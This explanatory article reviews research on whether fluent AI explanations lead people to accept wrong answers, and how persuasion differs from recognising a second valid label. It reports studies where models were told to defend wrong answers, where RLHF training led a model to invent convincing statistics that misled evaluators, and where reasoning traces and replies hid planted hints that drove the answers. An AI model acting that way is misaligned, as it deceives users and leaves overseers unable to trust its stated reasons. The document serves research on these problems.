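# Can convincing AI explanations lead people to wrong answers, and how can persuasion be told apart from seeing a second valid answer?

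## What is the concern about convincing explanations?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an explanation for any answer they give. The explanation may read well even when the answer is wrong, so researchers have asked whether explanations help people judge a model's answers or simply make people accept them. On an exam question, an answer key shows when someone has accepted a wrong answer. But many questions have no key, and some have more than one good answer, so a person who changes their mind after reading an explanation has not necessarily made a mistake.

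For example, in *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026), ten readers, most of them graduate students, picked the main frame of ten newspaper articles about migration from a list of 14. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a text emphasizes, such as its cost or its legality. The author of one article disapproved of a GPS device meant to help migrants cross the US border. One reader called the article's main frame moral, then saw an explanation, written by Meta's small open model Llama3-8B, for a different frame, "legality, constitutionality, and jurisprudence". The explanation cited phrases such as "unlawful activity" and "civil disobedience", and the device's encryption, which hides it from the Border Patrol. It considered one rival frame, security and defense, but didn't mention morality. Afterwards the reader wrote that it "made me think more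 about the legal consequences of distributing such devices". Another reader stayed with the moral frame, saying that the article's main concern was saving lives.

If the wavering reader switches, the answer sheet looks the same whether the switch is an improvement or a mistake. It is an improvement if the reader had skimmed past the encryption and, on a second look, finds that the legal side dominates the article. It is a mistake if the article does not support the legal frame. It is also a mistake, though a less visible one, if the reader gave in to a tidy argument and would have given in to an equally tidy one for a frame the article never touches.

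It is also not obvious that the legal frame is right. The list of frames goes back to *Policy Frames Codebook*, a manual by Boydstun, Card and colleagues. Its rules for immigration stories put unauthorized border crossings under Crime and Punishment and reserve Legality for matters such as visas, asylum, court hearings and legal status. Under the same rules, breaking an unjust law can be a moral theme, with Rosa Parks as the example, so "civil disobedience" may fit the reader's first answer better than the model's. But the manual lets context override these rules, and Alonso del Barrio and colleagues worked from one-line definitions, which describe Legality as the "rights, freedoms, and authority" of individuals, corporations and governments. A reader could defend the legal frame on that wording. Whether the switch was a mistake depends partly on which definitions the reader was supposed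 to apply.

### The terms

Here, an *explanation* is text that gives reasons for an answer, such as Llama3-8B's paragraph on why the GPS article is about legality. Papers also call it a rationale, a justification or "reasoning". Some recent models also print a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text before the final answer, such as pages of working on a physics problem.

An explanation is *grounded* if the item or checkable facts support its claims. The remark about encryption is grounded if the article describes the device as encrypted, but a remark that a judge had banned the device would not be grounded unless the article mentioned a judge. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. If a model picks the legal frame because the word "illegal" occurs often, and gives that as its reason, the explanation is faithful even if the frame is wrong. *From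 Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and that a convincing one can misreport what drove the answer. For that reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility, the usual word for how convincing an explanation seems.

Grounding is the more useful property for someone who has to decide whether an answer is right, because the reader can check it against the item but cannot look inside the model. It is not enough either, though, because true remarks can support the wrong conclusion. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) gives an example from a version of GPT-3. The task, natural language inference, is to say whether a text makes a statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. The text reported that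 a temple to Jupiter stood on a site in Roman times and that the church of Saint-Etienne followed in the fourth century. The statement was that the church had a temple to Jupiter and performed rituals. The model answered "false" but explained that the text does not say so, which is a reason to answer "open". When one author rated the model's explanations for 35 items, only about 60% both gave a plausible account of the sentences and supported the chosen answer.

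A *label* is the category or answer that a person or model assigns to an item. For example, the first reader labeled the GPS article "morality." *Frame* is used as defined above. In the standard example, one newspaper can report a protest as lost business and another can report it as a police matter. A *valid label* is one that the item supports under the task's definitions, whether or not most people choose it. Under the codebook, a story about a shortage of money for an anti-smoking program supports both "Economics" and "Capacity and Resources," so both labels are valid.

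*Human label variation* is disagreement between annotators (the people who assign labels) in which more than one of the labels is valid. The term comes from Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, who preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. In one item that Jiang and colleagues collected, most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically palatable. Annotators judged whether he therefore has a very large pundit following because of that stance, and they split 40%, 30% and 30% between true, open and false. Their explanations show that some took the question to be about how large the following is, and others about why the pundits follow him. Some papers use the term more loosely. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) applies it whenever annotators give the same item different labels,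 which would include simple mistakes, such as the six responses in which Jiang and colleagues found that the annotator had misread the sentences.

A person makes a *revision* when they change a label they had already given, as when the reader of the GPS article moves from the moral frame to the legal one. *Reliance* is following the model's answer, for instance by accepting its solution to a chemistry problem. *Overreliance* is following the model's answer when it is wrong. Reliance is distinct from revision because a person can rely on a model without having had an opinion first.

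### What "wrong" means in three kinds of task

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used exam problems, which have one checkable answer. These were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. An answer was wrong if it differed from the key, so accepting it was an error even if the participant had sensible reasons. Only participants who said they immediately knew the answer wrote down their own before seeing the model's, so the experiment mostly measures reliance on the model and provides little evidence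 about whether people revise their own answers.

Other questions have answers that are a matter of degree. One benchmark question used in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the benchmark's correct choice is "bedroom". The researchers had GPT-4o write one explanation for why a bedroom is plausible (it is private and quiet) and one for why it is not (many people share a bedroom). People then rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The paper points out that arguments like these add no new evidence. They draw attention to circumstances that would matter if they held. For example, a dropped glass probably breaks, unless it lands on a trampoline. There is no answer key for the ratings, and the nearest thing to a standard is the rating most people give without seeing an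 explanation. Moving from 5 to 4 after remembering that people share bedrooms is hardly a mistake, while moving from 5 to 2 looks like an overreaction, although there is no fixed point where overreaction begins.

Framing is a task in which an item can have several valid labels. Boydstun and colleagues say that their frames are not mutually exclusive and that one sentence can carry two or more. In *The Media Frames Corpus*, the collection from which the GPS article comes, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) found that individual annotators averaged between 2.0 and 3.7 frames per article. A label in such a task is wrong if the item does not support it under the definitions, not merely because it differs from the majority's label or the one in the dataset. Card and colleagues attribute some of the variation in their data to mistakes and misunderstandings, which they tried to minimize, and much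 of it to valid differences in interpretation, which they kept.

The instruction to choose a single *primary* frame complicates this. The codebook defines the primary frame as the one that comes across most strongly and is most likely to stick in the audience's mind. An explanation that points to a legal passage gives the reader a good reason to add Legality to the frames present in the article, but a weaker reason to make it the primary one. If the form allows only one answer, a reader who notices a second frame may record it in place of the first, and the data will show a change of mind even though the reader still sees the first frame in the article.

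Researchers can also misjudge whether a task has one right answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that natural language inference was considered an objective task, with one right answer per item, until studies found systematic disagreement in it. An experiment that scored people against the single official label would have counted some defensible answers as errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains in statistical terms that annotators may hold different beliefs about the correct label and may also express those beliefs unreliably. It makes sense to treat the remaining differences as noise around one truth only when beliefs about the label converge.

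### Two ways to miscount revisions

A *persuaded revision* results from how convincing the explanation is, and an equally convincing case for an invalid label would have produced it too. A *legitimate reconsideration* happens because the explanation pointed to something in the item that supports another valid label. If the reader of the GPS article would have moved just as readily to "cultural identity" (assuming that nothing in the article supports that frame), the move to Legality was a persuaded revision. If the passage on encryption prompted the move, it was a legitimate reconsideration. Checking the final label does not show which kind of revision occurred, because a persuaded revision can end on a valid label by luck. The distinction depends on what the person would have done with a different explanation, which cannot be determined from a single observed change.

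Counting every revision as persuasion is a mistake because it treats never changing an answer as ideal. A reader who went back to the article, found a passage they had missed and updated their answer would be counted as misled. It is also a mistake to count every revision as insight on the grounds that the task is subjective and the new label defensible, because the results would then hide manipulation. A model that nudged every reader of migration news toward crime and security would get credit for broadening their perspective.

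The two counts can be far apart. Suppose 100 readers see an explanation and 30 revise their answers. Of those 30, 10 would have followed any fluent argument and 20 responded to evidence in the text. The first count gives 30 persuaded readers, three times the true number, while the second gives none. A different model could also produce 30 revisions, but with 20 readers following any fluent argument and 10 responding to evidence. The revision rate alone would not distinguish the two models.

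Some of the confusion comes from the word "persuasion." *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it broadly, as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior, including manipulation. It also includes rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Both of the GPS reader's possible routes to the legal frame count as persuasion under this definition, but "persuaded revision" is a narrower term. The corresponding idea for reliance is appropriate reliance, which *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes as telling sound output from flawed output and acting on the difference. Under either idea, a lower rate of agreement with the model is not good in itself.

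### Who is affected

People who ask models for answers are the most exposed to being misled, because they often ask about things they cannot check. Palod and colleagues designed their experiment around this situation and report that the common forms of explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues had also warned that someone could deliberately use a specific, detailed explanation to make people believe the label it defends, because such an explanation seems correct and authoritative.

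Annotators who review a model's labels face a milder version of this problem, which can affect anyone who uses their data. In the final stage of work on the migration articles, Card and colleagues had two people label each article independently, then meet to discuss any disagreement about the primary frame. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues suggest that a model could replace the second person, as an annotator to argue with. That could draw attention to readings that a tired coder misses. But it could also raise agreement between people and the model without improving the labels, and a later evaluation that used those labels as its standard would overstate the model's accuracy.

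Convincing explanations can also affect training, because developers commonly train models on preference data, records of which of two answers a person preferred. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two such datasets in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Major public datasets still keep only one judgment per example, either because only one person gave it or because developers merged several into a consensus. If some of those judgments came from raters persuaded by a fluent explanation, training on them would reward the model for fluency. But discarding every judgment that an explanation changed would also remove those in which a rater had looked again and noticed more.

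## Why can a model explain a wrong answer convincingly?

A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece has to fit what comes before it. If the user or the model has already given a wrong answer, the text that fits best is usually text that supports it. Models have learned from a lot of writing in which people give reasons, so they can make a claim, cite a detail from the question and say why the alternatives fail. Many recent models work through a problem before they answer, which may catch errors. But a model can still write an explanation without checking its reasons against the question or against whatever produced the answer. The explanation can then be ungrounded, meaning the question doesn't support its reasons, or unfaithful, meaning its reasons don't reflect how the answer was produced.

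### Defending an assigned answer

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told models to defend wrong answers. They use "adversarial helpfulness" to mean an explanation that makes a wrong answer look right. For each of 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense, they picked a "second-best" answer by hand and prompted the model to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct, without acknowledging that other options were possible. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 2023 version of Anthropic's Claude, and their safeguards did little to stop them from defending the wrong answers.

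The researchers also used natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether a text makes a statement true, makes it false, or leaves it open. In one item, the text describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the statement says that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. The text plainly makes the statement true. Told to argue that the text leaves it open, GPT-4 wrote that the statement is accurate but isn't a comprehensive summary, since it omits the clothes and the path. Those remarks are correct, but the omissions don't affect whether the text makes the statement true.

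Ajwani and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the persuasion strategies in samples of these explanations. It identified this kind of reframing in 92 to 95% of the explanations for inference items. For the commonsense questions, it identified selective use of evidence in 67 to 79% and overstated confidence in 38 to 65%. The prompt used to generate the explanations required confidence, so the last figure partly reflects that instruction. The researchers didn't label explanations of correct answers for comparison, but they suspect those use the same strategies. If so, a reader could not use the strategies to spot a wrong answer.

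A model will produce an argument for any label, but a convincing argument needs some basis in the text. Ajwani and colleagues found it almost impossible, for people or models, to write a logical enough argument that a text contradicts a statement it makes true, so they had models argue only for the label "open".

Crowdworkers rated how convincing each second-best answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after they read the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. Two of the three open models used as stand-in raters also moved toward the wrong answers, although their ratings did not correlate with the human ones across items. The human results have two weaknesses. The three starting averages should have been about equal, because nobody had read an explanation yet, but they differ by up to 0.78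 points, which is more than any of the gains. Also, some second-best answers are not clearly wrong. One question asks what the government sometimes has too much of. The official answer is "control", and the models had to defend "trouble". A rater who finds "trouble" more convincing after reading the explanation may simply have noticed that it is also a reasonable answer.

The same researchers tested whether such explanations depend on real reasoning. They gave models a small branching diagram and asked for a route to a different endpoint, as an abstract version of arguing for another answer. Success fell as the diagrams grew. When the researchers replaced the orderly names of the points with random characters, success dropped to zero for every model except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The analogy between a diagram and an argument is loose, but the result suggests that the weaker models of 2024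 relied on wording when they could not work out the steps.

### Training on human approval

A model can explain a wrong answer convincingly partly because of how it is trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the first model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. Correctness affects those judgments only as far as people notice it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that hurried judges miss subtle errors and tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. Training can therefore reward a model for sounding right if that is easier to learn than being right.

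Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, Meta's Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from users' comparisons of pairs of model outputs on the website Chatbot Arena. With access to the passage, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers rewarded this model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that students usually write.

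Training barely improved correctness, but the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 percentage points with the specialized reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 in programming. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialized reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

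Before training, some of the model's arguments were plainly inconsistent, like one that began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. The programs also became harder to read. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

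Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary training. In the code, they found that the reward model was given the question, the options and the argument but never the passage, so it could not reward an answer for being correct. The code also cut the passages for the model in training so short that, by GPT-4o's judgment, the remaining text did not settle the question in roughly 86 to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems in the version with the general reward model, and also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they reintroduced both problems, accuracy stayed close to guessing.

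The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products optimized on user feedback. Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they had withheld the passage on purpose to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long documents.

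Nobody has overturned the human results, but given the dispute, the results on the passages show only how badly evaluators do when a model has been rewarded for arguments that its judge couldn't check against the source, not how often this happens in ordinary training. The rerun also suggests that letting the judge see the passage may help, because a model could then earn approval by being right.

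### Leaving out what drove the answer

Researchers find it hard to test whether an explanation is faithful because they have no true explanation to compare it with, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out. Instead, they usually change something in the prompt and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

Turpin and colleagues established this method in 2023. They added a bias to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, for instance by including an answer that a supposed expert favored, or by arranging the worked examples so that the positions of the correct options followed a pattern. The bias shifted the models' answers, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the idea to models that print a reasoning trace, planting six kinds of hint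 in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). The traces that omitted the hint were, if anything, longer than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, with claims such as that a Stanford professor favored it, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that someone had taken it from the answer key without authorization. Among the 10,276 responses where the model switched to the hinted option, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Traces acknowledged the model's supposed earlier choice least often, at 35.5%,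 compared with 79.4% for the stolen answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Two ways of scoring the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a model may give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a single change of answer is weak evidence that the hint caused it.

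Most people read the final answer and skip the trace. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint came up in 93% of traces and no final answers. Young calls this suppression. That word may be too strong, because the model was not asked to list its influences and a short answer leaves out a lot.

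Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked a model, after it produced a list, why an item was missing. They used requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where one item (here, Einstein) appeared in over 99% of normal responses. They inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning trace that told it to leave that item out. The *plausible* version gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The *extreme* version gave hatred of humans as the reason. They ran 50 requests 100 times each, so chance variation between runs matters less here. The table gives the share of lists that still contained the item, and the share of replies that gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

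| Model | Item still listed (extreme) | Item still listed (plausible) | Reason disclosed (extreme) | Reason disclosed (plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The replies typically gave respectable reasons instead of the inserted one, such as that the list favored a diversity of fields or scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century. Someone who read only the reply would have no reason to be suspicious. The disclosure rates are probably somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues describe asking the question after every list with an inserted sentence, including some lists that still had the item. If all the disclosures came from lists that had dropped it, DeepSeek-R1's rate would be about 63% for plausible reasons but still only 7% for extreme ones.

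Planted sentences are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes in ordinary prompts. In one case, a script contained a function that multiplies a random number by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. Google's Gemma-3-27B answered that the function returns values from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`. So the names were causing the mistake, and an explanation based on a range between a minimum and a maximum would have sounded right to anyone who didn't do the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues had another model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, run five to 15 such experiments per case and then write up the cause. They warn that even these write-ups are often compelling but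 probably wrong in part, so they scored everything against the measured outcomes instead.

There is also evidence that models' explanations of themselves carry real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests with planted biases find less and less as models improve, since better models stop falling for them. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgment. Other models then predict its judgment of a patient who differs in one or two respects, with and without having read the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

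(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the score is 20%, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 30 points. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanation also helped observers more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that explanations do more than sound plausible. But in 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed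 the men, contrary to the principle it had cited.

### When an unfaithful explanation misleads

An unfaithful explanation doesn't necessarily push people toward wrong answers. Suppose a model takes the answer to a physics problem from a key left in the prompt and then writes out a correct derivation. The explanation is unfaithful because the answer came from the key, but a student can still check the derivation and learn why the answer is right. Something similar may happen with logic puzzles. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported fewer than 2% of the helpful hints it received and 94.6% of the harmful ones. Leaving out a helpful hint makes an explanation less faithful but doesn't make the answer worse.

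The explanations in the experiments on wrong answers misled people mostly through poor grounding (invented statistics, selected facts or an answer to a different question). Ajwani and colleagues therefore distinguish adversarial helpfulness, which concerns explanations of incorrect answers, from unfaithfulness, which can occur whether the answer is correct or not.

Unfaithful explanations cause harm when people use them to judge the model. Someone who believed GPT-5.2's stated principle would wrongly predict its choice in the next dilemma. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) makes the related point that plausible but unfaithful explanations can leave users overconfident in a model's decisions. Such explanations can also hide a reason to check the answer. A reader who learns that an answer rests on what a professor supposedly thinks may look it up, but four sentences of chemistry supporting the same answer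 wouldn't prompt them to.

### What readers go by

Most readers don't check every claim, so they rely on cues such as ease of reading. They tend to think a statement is more likely to be true if it is easy to follow. This is a fair rule of thumb for human authors, because people who don't understand a subject usually struggle to write clearly about it. It is less reliable for language models, which can write clearly even when they are wrong. Crowdworkers in an experiment by Ajwani and colleagues rated GPT-4's explanations of second-best answers 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and 4.68 for factual correctness.

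The effect of fluency alone is less certain. The crowdworkers also read new arguments, and the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues saw different evidence after the model was trained. Isolating fluency would require keeping the reasons fixed and varying only how smoothly the text reads, which neither experiment did.

Comparison seems to make readers more discerning. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined they were reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI assistant. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the suggestions with various kinds of explanation, including some that the models were told to make false. When participants rated suggestions one at a time, trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 for every kind of explanation, with no significant differences. When they ranked suggestions side by side, they put those with deliberately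 false explanations below those with ordinary ones, but above a response that offered no reasons, only a claim of careful thought.

People normally see one explanation at a time, and in that condition the participants did not tell the two kinds apart. They couldn't see the model's workings in either condition, so whatever they noticed when ranking explanations must have been in the text, such as a reason that didn't suit the headline. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, which the hint experiments give reason to doubt. And they measured trust by asking participants about it, on a task with no single correct headline, so their results don't show how often people would accept a wrong answer.

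## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

People accept some wrong answers without any explanation, because they already believe them or trust the model. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers can use questions with known answers and show some people the model's answer alone and others the same answer with reasons. In most experiments with such questions, people followed the model more often when it gave an explanation, even if its answer was wrong. The experiments differ in how much harm this did, and in some, people who saw explanations still got more answers right overall.

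### The effect on right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the participant submitted the same wrong answer. Participants' confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer.

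Kim and colleagues registered the design and analysis of their main experiment in advance. They recruited 320 US adults and analyzed answers from 308, after excluding 12, mostly for failing an attention check. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, they saw a response from "Theta", a made-up assistant. The researchers had prepared these responses by asking GPT-4o why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was. Theta was wrong on four of the eight questions. Half of its responses included an explanation and half included links to sources, in every combination. Participants got no feedback on their answers. The table gives the share of participants whose answer matched Theta's.

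| Theta's response | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In responses without sources, an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Participants also became more confident in both cases. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. Participants rated explained right and wrong answers almost equally well justified, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7 on average.

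People agreed with Theta's unexplained answers more often when those answers were wrong because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the one participants would have guessed anyway. Without explanations, 78% already agreed with wrong answers. The explanations therefore account for only a small part of the 82.8% who accepted an explained wrong answer, and they also had less room to raise agreement.

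*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model older than GPT-4o that was behind the early ChatGPT. The study divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and had them judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. People with no help judged 59% of the claims correctly, and people who read the model's explanation judged 74% correctly. When the model had judged a claim correctly, people with explanations scored 87%, compared with 61% for people with no help. When the model was wrong, they scored 35%, compared with 49% for people with no help and 50% expected from guessing. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

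None of the five groups saw the model's label without an explanation, so the drop from 49% to 35% combines the effect of the wrong label with the effect of the explanation.

### More reliance without more accuracy

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. Their 320 participants made predictions about real people from a short table of facts. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, using details such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether a person in a US census dataset earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o's predictions were right in about 67 to 69% of the student cases and 72 to 76% of the census cases.

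Some participants saw only GPT-4o's label. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The study tested these four conditions on two datasets, with 40 people in each of the eight groups. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had chosen correctly.

The type of explanation affected how often people followed the model (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = 0.03). The F value compares variation between groups with variation within them. The p value means that differences at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the type of explanation had no effect. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in reliance after allowing for the rest of the design. In pairwise comparisons, people followed the model more often with neutral explanations than with the label alone (p = 0.03). The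 increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of statistical significance, and extremely persuasive explanations produced no further increase.

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the conditions (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that it would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. They also found no evidence for their expectation that persuasive explanations would weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

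People relied on GPT-4o more without becoming more accurate, which is odd because it was right about 70% of the time. If explanations raised reliance by 10 points on right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy should rise by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. For accuracy to stay the same, reliance on wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as much as on right ones.

An exploratory analysis, which was not part of the registered plan, suggests that the explanations made people worse at noticing the model's mistakes. People who saw only the label followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations this difference shrank, because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. A new experiment is needed to confirm this. It is also possible that accuracy changed by a point or two and that 80 people per condition were too few to detect it.

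### Style and length

Marusich and colleagues suggest that people found the explanations meant to be extremely persuasive unconvincing. These explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and participants took longer to respond to them. A smaller share of people were more accurate than the model when they saw mildly persuasive (22.5%) or extremely persuasive (23.8%) explanations than when they saw a neutral explanation (31.2%) or the label alone (30.0%), but this difference was not significant. The experiment gives little reason to think that telling a model to be as persuasive as possible makes its explanations more dangerous than neutral ones.

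Readers may be less likely to notice extra length than exaggerated language. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Marusich and colleagues kept the length of their explanations roughly equal across styles, so their results don't conflict with this. In the 2024 paper, adjusting the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence partly remedied the problem. Users' confidence moved closer to the model's, and users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests explanations can help people judge an answer if the wording is less certain when the model is less likely to be right.

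### Sources and contradictions

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when there was no explanation, adding links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. When links were already present, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points, but it also raised agreement with wrong ones by 8.7 points, which undid much of the drop that links had produced.

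Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly only 37.0% of the time if they clicked on a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't click, and 19.5% if they had no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that false or irrelevant sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

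Si and colleagues gave one group ten paragraphs from Wikipedia instead of an explanation. Of the claims that the model got wrong, this group judged 54% correctly, compared with 35% for the group given explanations. But they took 2.53 minutes per claim, while the explanation group took 1.01. People shown both the explanation and the paragraphs were no more accurate than those shown only the paragraphs.

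Another group read two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it was that Neptune has 14 moons, which actually supports the claim. A reader who sees such an argument next to a sound one has a good chance of noticing the mistake. Reading both sides reduced overreliance, but these readers were no more accurate overall than those who read the Wikipedia paragraphs.

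Contradictions also occurred by accident in Kim and colleagues' materials. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Another said that skin contains more water than lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations (p = 0.002). Average agreement with wrong answers that had no explanation was about 73%.

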